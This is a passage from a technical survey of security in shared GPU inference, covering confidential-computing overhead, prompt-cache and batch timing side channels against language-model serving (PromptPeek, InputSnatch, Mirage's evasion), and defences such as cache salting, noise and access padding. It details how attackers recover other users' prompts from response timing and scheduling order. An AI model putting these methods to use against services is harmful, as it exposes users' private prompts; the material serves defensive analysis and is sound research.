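A developer can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernels so that the CPU can start them all with one command. When the test program ran each step as a single graph, confidential mode lengthened the step by 4 percent instead of 140.

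Copying the chosen tokens back to the CPU can slow inference even more. Serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU has to wait. With unmodified SGLang, another widely used serving program, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput.

Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes most of this loss. With this and other changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a difference of less than 1 percent for Qwen2.5-72B with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256. At other lengths, the difference was at most 6.5 percent. Qwen2.5-72B takes longer per step than Qwen3-8B, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of model. But they also report that the new worker cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without encryption.

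### Model loading and the KV cache

The delay on large transfers cannot be hidden in the same way. The B200 received data from the CPU at 51.6 gigabytes a second without the confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report rates of about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another with the mode on. They traced the limit to encryption on the CPU, which used only one core per GPU, and adding threads did not help.

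At these speeds, loading the 16 gigabytes of weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. This hardly matters for a service that loads its model once a day. But suppose a provider switches between models and each one works for only 10 seconds before the next replaces it:

| Transfer speed | Loading time | Time per cycle | Throughput relative to no encryption |
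|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 51.6 GB/s (not encrypted) | 0.3 s | 10.3 s | 1.00 |
| 10 GB/s | 1.6 s | 11.6 s | 0.89 |
| 3.5 GB/s | 4.6 s | 14.6 s | 0.71 |

The same applies to the KV cache. Some services move the caches of inactive conversations to the server's main memory and bring them back when the user returns. Moving 10 gigabytes out and back takes about 0.4 seconds without encryption and 2 seconds with encryption, at 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid advise against moving the KV cache this way in confidential mode.

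Services that run prefill and decode on separate servers normally send the KV cache directly from GPU memory to the network. The confidential mode does not support this, so the cache has to pass through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a service.

NVIDIA plans to replace bounce buffers with direct encrypted access to the virtual machine's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster but give no figures. Direct access requires a Blackwell GPU and a compatible CPU and was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

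### Measurements on one GPU and on several

An early study of language models on confidential Hopper GPUs (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured two models on a Google Cloud machine with one H100.

| Hardware | Model | Load | Prompt and answer (tokens) | Throughput lost | Measured by |
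|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| One H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests a second | Not reported | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | Not reported | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 64 at once | Not reported | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 64 at once | Not reported | 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
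| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | 1 to 32 at once | 1,024 and 256 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 1,024 and 2,048 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 1,024 and 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 at once | 1,024 and 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 at once | 8,192 and 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |

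Wang and colleagues report the H100 gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the lower, confidential throughput. Their figures are the percentage of extra GPUs a provider would need to make up the loss, while the table shows the share of throughput lost.

They also report that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token. This is a poor measure of the delay in a normal service, because the test sent requests several times faster than the GPU could answer them. Even without the confidential mode, the first token from Mistral took nearly five minutes on average, so most of the extra wait probably came from a longer queue.

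Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the loss, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between their results and the best B200 results comes from hardware and how much from software. Unmodified SGLang on a B200 lost even more than the H100 did, so a newer GPU does not guarantee a small loss.

NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average loss over all fourteen settings in its table is 3.9 percent, so 96 percent would be more typical. NVIDIA also ran the comparison without symmetric memory, an SGLang option intended to speed up communication between GPUs. A provider that normally uses this option might lose more.

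When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, encryption also slows the links between them. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth over NVLink, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The loss depends on how the GPUs divide the work. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs, so they have to combine their results after every layer. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the eight-GPU throughput.

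The loss also shrank as answers got longer. On eight GPUs with 1,024-token prompts, it fell from 14.4 percent for 256-token answers to 1.1 percent for 2,048-token answers, though single runs varied by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to prefill, in which the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once. Longer answers spread the resulting delay over more decode steps.

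This explanation does not fit all their results. They measured no loss with a 32,768-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer, which involves far more prefill per answer token than any of these cases. In another test with the same prompt length but 256-token answers and different settings, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5 percent. Some of the loss may therefore be a fixed delay for each request or step, which matters less when the GPU has more to compute.

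Training on eight B200s lost more throughput because the GPUs constantly exchange data. A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters lost 10 percent, and a 41-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token lost 12 percent. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised the second model's throughput loss to 19 percent.

Even these losses are small compared with those of purely cryptographic methods, which compute on data while it stays encrypted. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of these methods at a factor of 100 to 10,000.

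### Why a protected tenant needs a whole GPU

Each protected virtual machine needs at least one whole GPU, so for a small tenant, unused capacity matters much more than the throughput lost to encryption.

The tenant may struggle to fill that capacity with its own work, because NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list MPS as unsupported in confidential mode.

On Hopper, a tenant who needs more than one H100 has to take all eight in the server. If the model needs only two, 75 percent of the GPUs sit idle unless the tenant has other work for them. Blackwell allows smaller groups, such as the four B200s in Asad and Grunseid's test.

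NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the software that runs protected containers under Kubernetes also require all GPUs on a host to be configured for confidential computing. Suppose three customers each need one protected GPU on an eight-GPU server. The provider can leave the other five idle, reserve them for other customers who need protection, or run ordinary jobs on them in confidential mode. If those jobs lost 15 percent of their throughput, as Mistral did on the H100, the five GPUs would do as much work as 4.25 GPUs outside confidential mode.

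MIG could solve the problem for small tenants by giving each protected virtual machine one instance, but Gu and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined MIG with the confidential mode. They cite an NVIDIA white paper that lists the combination as an official configuration, but the August 2025 version of the white paper and that month's release notes list only modes that assign whole GPUs. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page for an early version of its container software also excludes virtual GPUs. A provider that wants to sell protected fractions of a GPU should therefore check its driver's release notes for explicit support.

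NVIDIA has extended the mode to larger systems. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, it advertises a single protected domain of 72 GPUs for the Vera Rubin generation. This could suit a company that trains or serves very large models, but it doesn't help a tenant that needs a seventh of a GPU.

If NVIDIA releases a driver for protected MIG instances, strangers will again share a chip, and the leaks between partitions could return. Encrypting transfers to the CPU would not affect the reads that Gu and colleagues timed within the attacker's own instance, and disabling the performance counters would not stop an attack that doesn't use them. Slower launches would change the pattern the attacker's classifier must recognise, but the attacker could record new examples in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues had no driver, so they could not test whether the attack would still work.

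## Shared prompt caches: the price of separating tenants

Confidential computing keeps the provider from reading a tenant's data, but it does not separate the users of one model from each other. Users of a public chatbot share one serving process but don't run their own programs on the GPU, so they cannot probe the GPU's caches as SparLeak did. They can still time the answers to their own prompts, and those times may depend on what other people have asked.

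### How prefix caching leaks

In prefill, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same keys and values until they differ. Prefix caching computes this common part once, keeps it in the KV cache and reuses it for later prompts. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of two users who ask for an IT expert's help, one to install Windows and the other to install Linux. The second request can reuse the cached keys and values for everything before the name of the operating system.

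Reusing a cached prompt prefix makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for a 1,024-token prefix and about 300 milliseconds for a 4,096-token prefix, using Llama 3.1 8B on an L40S GPU. A user who sends a guess and gets a fast answer can conclude that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

The serving program finds reusable text by comparing keys. As *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains, it divides a prompt into blocks of *B* tokens and computes

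key of the first block = H(first *B* tokens)

key of each later block = H(key of the previous block, next *B* tokens)

where H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint. Because each key depends on the one before it, two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. Nothing in the formula identifies the user, so anyone who sends the same text gets the same keys.

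The size of a block limits what an attacker can guess. The serving program vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens, and an attacker must guess all 16 correctly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block of unknown text has 10⁸⁰ possible contents. SGLang can match single tokens, which leaves at most 100,000 possibilities at each step. Guessing is therefore easiest when the software matches small units or when the attacker already knows most of a block.

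### Recovering other users' prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented the PromptPeek attack in *I Know What You Asked* at the security conference NDSS in 2025. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), it reconstructs other users' prompts token by token when serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang share the KV cache between users. The attacker observes the order of the answers rather than their exact timing. Some schedulers first serve the waiting request with the longest cached prefix. If the attacker sends a guess among dummy requests and the guess is correct, it is answered before the dummies sent ahead of it, and the attacker moves on to the next token.

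Recovering a prompt through a shared cache takes many requests. Sun and Xiao report that PromptPeek surrounds its guesses with batches of dummy requests, each batch larger than the number of requests the server can process at once. They also report that the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2025), which measures the time to the first token, needs an average of about 113 queries per recovered token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt would take about 11,300 queries.

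PromptPeek also depends on the scheduler. Sun and Xiao examined ten serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, and found that all ten now admit requests in order of arrival by default. Keeping this default removes the overtaking signal without losing any cached work, but the first token still arrives sooner after a correct guess.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) used that timing to attack a simulated medical service that ran Llama 2 70B under vLLM on eight A40 GPUs. Patients filled in six fields, such as age, disease and symptoms, and the service inserted them into a fixed prompt. The attacker guessed one field at a time, in order, and used real conversations between patients and doctors to choose likely values. With about 600 timings collected beforehand, the attacker could correctly judge whether a field matched in at least 97 percent of cases.

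The researchers ran the attack with and without practical limits. The limits were five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and room for 250,000 tokens in the cache. Two of their four ways of choosing guesses did best:

| How the attacker chose guesses | Limits | Disease recovered | All fields recovered | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Links between fields | None | 59.0% | 26.5% | 2,904 |
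| Links between fields | All three | 54.0% | 12.5% | 1,086 |
| Word probabilities | None | 67.5% | 49.0% | 502,720 |
| Word probabilities | All three | 62.0% | 9.5% | 2,247 |

Recovering half of the complete forms took about half a million attempts and almost 22 hours on average, longer than many services keep a prompt in the cache. Learning the disease in roughly half of the cases took only about a thousand attempts. The 62 percent figure is less reliable because those runs averaged 348 seconds, which exceeds the intended five-minute limit.

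The fixed form made the attack much easier than one on free-form conversation would be. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker learns that somebody has a disease but not who, unless the prompt contains a name.

InputSnatch also works better against larger models, because they take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time and is easier to recognise. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) repeated the attack with 500 possible names and 500 conditions. The attack recovered both in 59.4 percent of cases from a model with 14 billion parameters, 34.2 percent from one with 8 billion and none from one with 1.8 billion. The server handled only one request at a time, which also made the signal clearer.

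Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns them to anyone who asks a similar question. A hit skips the whole computation, and Zheng and colleagues could always tell it from a miss. In a simulated legal service, they found a question close enough to the victim's in 43 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the area of law. A hit also gives the attacker the answer the model wrote for the victim, so hiding the timing alone would not protect that answer.

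### What commercial services and serving software do

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024. *From Models to Services* reports that the audit detected prompt caching at eight of them, seven of which shared the cache between users. The cache sharing that the attacks require therefore existed in commercial services, though the auditors sent their own prompts and did not recover a stranger's.

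Providers now describe narrower sharing in their documentation. According to Sun and Xiao, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks each describe a cache as limited to an organization, workspace or account, and Fireworks gives timing attacks as the reason. The audit may not have caused all of these limits. Zheng and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI and DeepSeek already isolated prefix caches. That is hard to reconcile with widespread sharing unless the practice differed between products or changed during the year.

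Separating caches by account does not protect everyone. A company that builds a chatbot on a provider's model may send all its users' prompts through one account, and resellers do the same for their customers. The provider then sees a single tenant, so these users can still share a cache. Sun and Xiao say they and others have found real resellers that merge their clients in this way.

A vLLM operator can separate users with a salt, an extra value that goes into the cache key of a prompt's first block. Since every later key depends on the first, different salts separate the entire prompt. The operator has to supply a salt with each request, because vLLM's keys otherwise depend only on the text. The salt should come from the system that authenticates users, since anyone who could choose another tenant's salt would share that tenant's cache. Any cache outside vLLM must also include the salt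 in its keys. Sun and Xiao cite a case in which a shared storage layer left the salt out, and the timing leak returned.

### What separate caches cost

Separate caches make the GPU compute the same text once per tenant instead of once for all of them. Suppose a request would take 100 milliseconds of GPU time without any reuse, and 30 of these go to a prefix that other tenants have already sent. A shared cache reduces the request to 70 milliseconds. Separate caches bring it back to 100, so the GPU serves only 70 requests in the time it could have served 100. If *s* is the prefix's share of the full GPU time, then

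ratio = 1 − *s*

This is the loss for tenants who each send the prefix only once while it would remain in the cache. A tenant who sends it *n* times has to compute it only the first time, so the average extra work falls to *s*/*n* and

ratio = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *s*/*n*)

| Share of GPU time for the prefix (*s*) | One request per tenant | Two requests per tenant | Ten requests per tenant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
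| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 37.5% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

A large company that sends the same instructions thousands of times an hour therefore loses almost nothing by having its own cache. The loss is greatest when the operator gives each user a separate cache on a service with a long system prompt and many users who ask only one question each.

The formula leaves out memory. The server in *InputSnatch* could cache about 250,000 tokens. If 100 tenants use the same 2,000-token system prompt, a shared cache stores it once and uses less than 1 percent of that capacity, while separate caches store it 100 times and use 80 percent. The extra copies push out other prompts, including the tenants' own, which the GPU then also has to recompute.

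How much tenants would share depends on the service. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) compared reuse in two datasets. In ShareGPT, which contains conversations, reuse was 25.49 percent between users and 7.06 percent within a user's own requests. In a dataset of prompts for various tasks, the figures were 63.10 percent and zero. If these are shares of prompt tokens and prefill takes half of the GPU's time, *s* would be about 13 percent for the conversations and 32 percent for the tasks.

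The same study found that separate caches delayed the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent with Llama 2 13B and 8.3 to 38.9 percent with Llama 2 70B. The recomputation that lowers throughput also causes this delay, which was again greater for the larger model.

### Sharing some text but not all of it

A provider doesn't have to choose between one cache for everybody and one for each user. Several designs keep part of the saving:

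| Design | What different tenants can reuse | What an attacker may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for all | Any text | Whether somebody sent a given text |
| Public prefixes only | Approved templates and instructions | Which template somebody used |
| Selective isolation | Text that a classifier considers harmless | Private text that the classifier misses |
| A key per customer | Nothing from other customers | Prompts of the same customer's other users |
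| A key per user | Nothing from other users | Nothing about other users through cache hits |

Sharing only public prefixes loses little cache reuse when the system prompt is nearly all the text that tenants have in common. The software can leave the system prompt's cache keys unsalted and add the salt at the first block of the user's own text, as *Governing the KV Cache* suggests. Tenants then share the system prompt's cache entries but nothing after them. An attacker can still find out which public system prompt is in use, which is harmless for a general assistant but perhaps not for a service that has a separate one for each illness.

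Selective isolation aims to preserve more of the cache's benefit than full separation does. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, keeps new text private until a detector classifies it as safe to share. *CachePrune* (2026) describes a similar system that shares only the parts it classifies as non-sensitive, on the grounds that full separation removes most of the benefit of caching. Both systems depend on accurate classification, because a false alarm wastes GPU time and a missed secret remains exposed.

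Even a perfect text classifier would not remove every risk. Many services search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt. The documents may be public, but knowing which ones were chosen reveals what the user asked about. Sun and Xiao tested this with 48 Wikipedia articles. Their attacker knew when the victim had asked a question and tried to identify which of four passages the service had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 97 percent of cases on an idle server and 85 percent at half load, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

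CacheSolidarity, another of the defences that Sun and Xiao examined, lets the first request from another tenant reuse a block and then restricts later reuse. Its records of which blocks to restrict created a new signal that the attacker could use to tell whether the victim had sent a particular text, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Advantage is the attacker's chance of answering "yes" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of answering "yes" when it isn't, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

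Giving each customer a separate cache key is the simplest of these designs, and it usually has little effect on throughput because customers with a lot of traffic reuse their own text. A customer whose users do not trust each other needs separate keys within its account, and only the customer's own software has the information to assign them. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept a key from that software instead of using one key per account.

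### Delaying answers instead of recomputing

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps one cache for all tenants. The GPU reuses the stored keys and values, produces the answer early and moves on to other requests. A gateway between the server and the user then hides the speedup by holding the answer until the time it would have arrived without the cache.

Mirage does this only when somebody appears to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The first passes without delay. A second soon after locks the prefix for that user, and the count takes about 138 seconds without further guesses to fall back to the limit. While the prefix is locked, the gateway holds every answer until about 97 percent of genuine cache misses would have been answered, plus a margin. It delays all tokens of an answer by the same amount, because delaying only the first would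 make the others arrive in a telltale burst. It also releases simultaneous answers in random order, which removes the signal that PromptPeek uses.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, this defence cut the success rate of InputSnatch from 59.4 to 0.4 percent and that of the Early Bird attack from 92.4 to 0.2 percent. On Llama 3 8B, a legitimate first request took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without a defence, but 418 milliseconds during an attack.

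Yan and Zhang measured throughput with Llama 3 8B and up to 16 requests in progress. With a separate cache for each tenant, the server reached its limit near 14 requests a second. When 24 requests arrived per second, Mirage completed about 1.6 times as many as the server with separate caches and matched the undefended server. Separate caches therefore allowed 1/1.6 = 0.625 of the undefended throughput, so *s* in the formula is 37.5 percent and a provider would need 60 percent more GPUs.

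These figures are Yan and Zhang's own, for one model and one workload. They say the ratio matches their theory, but they calculated the prefix's share of the work from that ratio instead of measuring it separately, so the match doesn't independently confirm the theory. Mirage was still keeping up at 24 requests a second, so its limit may be higher. The loss would be much smaller for tenants who reuse their own prompts or ask for long answers.

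Mirage's security proof makes three assumptions. First, every guess counts against the same prefix, which Mirage has already classed as sensitive and locked. Second, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more to an attacker who knows when the first token arrived. Third, first-token arrival times have nearly the same distribution after cache hits as after misses. If the two distributions differ by at most δ (on a scale from 0 to 1), an attacker's advantage from one delayed answer is also at most δ.

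The proof does not give a value for δ, so Yan and Zhang estimated it by training classifiers to tell delayed hits from misses. Their headline estimate of 0.06 would mean at least 17 guesses per bit of information, but it comes from their smallest model, where the leak was already weakest. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best classifier scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The same calculation would give a δ of 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, or about four guesses per bit. A better classifier could raise the estimate further.

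The free first guess is also a weakness, because although it reveals little about a long secret, it can reveal simple facts, such as whether somebody recently sent a particular document. A patient attacker could also wait for the count to fall between guesses. In an idealised test in which Mirage reset the count before each guess and the victim's text stayed in the cache, this approach succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. Yan and Zhang argue that other traffic would push the victim's text out during the waits. That is plausible on a busy server, but Sun and Xiao report that some providers say they keep prompts for up to 24 hours.

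Counting guesses separately for each user prevents false alarms. When Yan and Zhang used one count for all users, Mirage delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests that shared a sensitive prefix. Separate counts removed these delays in a simulation. However, an attacker with several authenticated accounts would apparently get one guess without delay from each account.

### The saved time reaches other requests

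Mirage keeps its throughput because the GPU uses the time saved by a cache hit to process other requests. Sun and Xiao found that an attacker can also detect the hit through those requests.

Serving programs work in steps, each with a maximum number of tokens. If a cached prefix removes 1,024 tokens of work, every request waiting behind it moves forward. In one test, 16 requests queued behind such a cache hit all finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker sends a guessed prefix along with short requests of its own and checks which step the short ones finish in. Delaying the response to the guess doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need to see that response.

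With real traffic patterns replayed on an L40S at up to half its capacity, a single attempt revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. Each attempt was a very short burst of 20 to 176 requests, depending on the text's length. On an H100, the advantage for texts of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens was at least 0.98 at a quarter of capacity. At half of capacity, it fell to 0.85 and 0.66 respectively, mainly because the victim's text had often left the cache.

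The attack can check whether the cache contains a text that the attacker already has, but it cannot reconstruct an unknown prompt. Sun and Xiao cautiously estimate that a reported match is correct at least 62 percent of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, but perhaps only 14 percent of the time if one in 1,000 is. They did not test a commercial service.

They also did not test Mirage, but it appears to be vulnerable. It leaves the scheduling unchanged, and the attacker's short requests need not begin with the prefix that Mirage guards, so the gateway would probably not delay them. Yan and Zhang's classifiers used only the timing of the guesses themselves.

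Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. Let ε be the largest advantage that a defence allows an attacker. A tenant's average benefit from a text that *k* other accounts sent is then at most

*R* × *k* × ε

where *R* is the range over which the benefit can vary. If response times lie between 0 and 1 second, five other accounts have sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can make the tenant's answers at most 0.05 seconds faster on average. If ε is zero, so is the benefit. This holds for tenants within ordinary rate limits, however the provider identifies them.

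A provider cannot hide cache hits perfectly and also give the saved GPU time to other customers. Sun and Xiao describe a way to hide hits perfectly on one server by sending every answer at the time it would have left with separate caches. During the saved time, the GPU can either sit idle, which saves some electricity, or run the provider's own work, as long as that work never delays a customer. Either way, the provider serves no more customers than with separate caches. It may serve fewer, because the software must also pause to cover uncertainty about how long the skipped work would have taken.

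### Leaks between requests in one batch

Requests can also affect each other's answers without a cache. In principle, each answer in a batch depends only on its own prompt, but dynamic quantization can break this rule. This method stores numbers with fewer bits and uses the largest value present to set the scale while the model runs. If that value is the largest in the whole batch, one user's prompt changes how precisely the model stores another user's numbers.

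Suppose the scale has 127 steps from zero to the largest value. If the largest value in a user's own request is 2, a value of 0.50 is rounded to 0.504. If another user's request in the batch contains a 20, the steps are ten times as large and the same value is rounded to 0.472. This difference can change a word in the answer, so a user who repeats a prompt might be able to tell what kind of request was processed beside it. A Google DeepMind study found more than 200 public models in which dynamic quantization lets one request affect another, though this is not evidence that prompts were stolen from all of them.

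In some mixture-of-experts models, requests in the same batch affect each other more strongly. With expert-choice routing, each expert picks a limited number of tokens from the batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. Sun and Xiao cite *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), in which an attacker who knew the model's weights and controlled the rest of the batch could read the victim's prompt. Few customers of a commercial service would have that much control.

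Never putting two tenants in one batch would stop these leaks, but it could reduce throughput far more than separate caches would. Suppose 16 tenants each send one request to a model with 16 gigabytes of weights, and each request has half a gigabyte of KV cache. In one batch, the requests share a single pass through the weights, so generating one token for each tenant requires reading 16 + 8 = 24 gigabytes. In separate batches, it requires reading 16 × 16.5 = 264 gigabytes. If memory reads limit the speed, separate batches have 24/264, or about 0.09, of the shared batch's throughput, and the provider needs 11 times as many GPUs to serve the same load.

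Changing the calculation lowers throughput much less, because software can choose the scale separately for each request or fix it in advance without leaving hardware idle. Removing every difference also requires arithmetic that gives the same results at any batch size, since the order of additions can change the last digits. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26 lacks the kernels for this.

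## Noise, detection and grouping tenants by trust

Most of the defences so far keep tenants apart or make the GPU do the same work whatever the secret is. A provider that tolerates some leakage can keep more throughput by adding noise to the signal, isolating tenants only when it suspects an attack, or letting tenants share hardware only with others they trust.

### Why repetition defeats noise

Suppose a secret has two equally likely values, and an operation takes 10 microseconds longer with one than with the other. The attacker's readings also contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 microseconds. The attacker can then pick the right value from a single reading about 98 percent of the time. If the provider adds random delays that raise the standard deviation to 25 microseconds, that falls to 58 percent.

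The attacker can respond by taking more readings of the same secret and averaging them. If each error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the sum of *n* errors has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. The standard deviation of the average is therefore

σ / √*n*

If σ grows tenfold, *n* must grow a hundredfold to keep this value the same. In the example, 10 readings bring the attacker back to 74 percent and 100 readings to 98 percent. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the attacker took 5,000 readings a second, so 100 readings would take 0.02 seconds.

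The noise also slows the victim. A delay chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 87 microseconds has a standard deviation of 25 microseconds and adds 43 microseconds on average. GPT-Neo 1.3B launched kernels no more than about 160 microseconds apart on average, so delaying every launch could make a run at least 27 percent longer. The attacker can also estimate the undelayed time from fewer readings by taking the shortest one instead of the average, because some delays are close to zero. In this example, that would take about 30 readings instead of 100.

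Repeating a measurement helps an attacker average out noise only while the secret stays the same. A model's architecture doesn't change over thousands of runs, but a private prompt may pass through the GPU only once. The attacker then gets one recording of its prefill and can't average out the noise, because later readings concern other text. Repeating a guess against a shared prompt cache rarely helps either, because the first try adds the guess to the cache, and the next would produce a hit regardless of what the victim sent.

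An attacker can get repeated readings of a prompt that a user sends only once, because a program may retry a failed request and an agent may resend the same conversation at every step. The attacker can also average readings over the steps of a single answer. This can reveal something that stays constant, such as which model is running, but not a word that appears once.

### Random memory accesses and fixed numbers of them

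*RCoal* (Kadam, Zhang and Jog, 2018) is an early comparison of the security gained and the speed lost by adding randomness on a GPU. The victim in the paper is a server that encrypts text with AES, a standard encryption method. The attacker is a remote customer who tries to learn the server's secret key by sending many texts, receiving the encrypted versions and recording how long each took.

The leak comes from coalescing. When several of the 32 threads in a warp read neighbouring data, the GPU merges their requests into fewer memory accesses. The number of accesses during encryption depends on the key, and more accesses take longer. An attacker can calculate how many accesses each possible value of part of the key would have caused. The correct value is the one whose predicted counts correlate best with the recorded times.

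RCoal divides a warp into smaller groups, merges requests only within a group and can assign threads to groups at random. The attacker can then no longer predict the number of accesses exactly. Kadam and colleagues estimate the number of observations needed for a 99 percent chance of success as

observations ≈ 11 / ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the attacker's predictions and the actual numbers of accesses. This is the averaging rule in another form, since a tenth of the correlation requires a hundred times as many observations. With four equal groups per warp, ρ falls to 0.20 and the attack needs 24 times as many observations. With 16 groups, ρ is 0.03 and the attack needs 961 times as many.

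The original attack needs an estimated one million timings, which an attacker can collect in half an hour. Collecting 961 times as many takes about 20 days. That would deter most attackers, but a server that keeps the same key for a year would still be vulnerable in principle.

RCoal's reported slowdown was 5 to 28 percent, but this was on a simulated GPU with its caches switched off. *BCoal*, a later study by Kadam, Zhang and Jog, found that RCoal stops protecting the key when the caches are on, because the hardware that handles cache misses merges the redundant accesses RCoal creates to the same data. A provider using RCoal would therefore have to switch off the caches as well. RCoal's most secure setting took more than nine times as long as a normal GPU to encrypt large texts.

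BCoal instead pads each read by a warp to a preset number of memory accesses. AES never needs more than 16 accesses per read, so if a read needs 12, BCoal adds four to reach 16. If every read makes exactly 16, an attacker can't learn anything about the key from the count, even by repeating the measurement. Allowing either 1 or 16 accesses is faster but leaks a little information about the key.

| Defence | Observations the attack needs, relative to no defence | Slowdown | Baseline |
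|---|---:|---:|---|
| RCoal, random groups | 24 to 961 times as many | 5–28% | GPU without caches |
| RCoal, no merging at all | No number is enough | Over nine times the running time | Normal GPU |
| BCoal, 1 or 16 accesses | 37 times as many | 5% | Normal GPU |
| BCoal, always 16 accesses | No number is enough | 15% | Normal GPU |

The extra accesses have to resemble the real ones. An early version of BCoal let them go anywhere in the program's memory, while the real accesses in the last stage of encryption all went to one table. The two kinds therefore hit the cache at different rates, so an attacker could filter out the extra ones over many observations. Restricting the extra accesses to that table solved this.

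Kadam and colleagues tested BCoal only in a simulator and with at most 1,000 texts in an attack, so the claim that no number of observations is enough depends on their proof, which assumes that real and extra accesses behave alike in the cache. GPU makers would also have to change the hardware. For other GPU programs, a version with three fixed sizes caused an average slowdown of only 1.15 percent, but Kadam and colleagues did not attack those programs.

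Adding randomness to language models has worked less well. Chen and colleagues mixed random tokens into sparse attention, but this lowered the quality of the answers more than it hindered the attack.

### Hiding a model's layout in memory

Randomness works better when the attacker has to reconstruct an arrangement that the provider can change. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) uses randomness to protect model weights from an attacker who can record traffic on the bus between CPU and GPU or copy the GPU's memory. Serving software normally stores weights in long, continuous blocks in the order of the model's layers, which makes a raw copy easy to reassemble.

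CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages across GPU memory. The GPU's address translation still presents the model with an orderly layout, so its kernels need no changes. CloakLM can also fill idle time on the bus with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over it.

Without CloakLM, Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a memory copy in about eight hours, by trying different orders of its blocks until the output was right. CloakLM prevented them from reconstructing even 64 megabytes in the same time. Because of the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes also took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds.

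This is evidence against one method of reconstruction. A cleverer attacker might sort the pages by the values they contain. If the stolen model were a modified version of a public one, its pages would probably resemble the original's pages, and anyone can look up the order of those. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

CloakLM does not address the leaks between tenants discussed so far. Jain and colleagues exclude timing, shared caches, power draw and switching between programs. Scattering a model's pages does not change how often the model launches kernels or how long its answers are. The extra bus traffic might incidentally obscure a neighbour's measurements of the bus, but Jain and colleagues did not test this, and the traffic would slow other tenants who need the bus.

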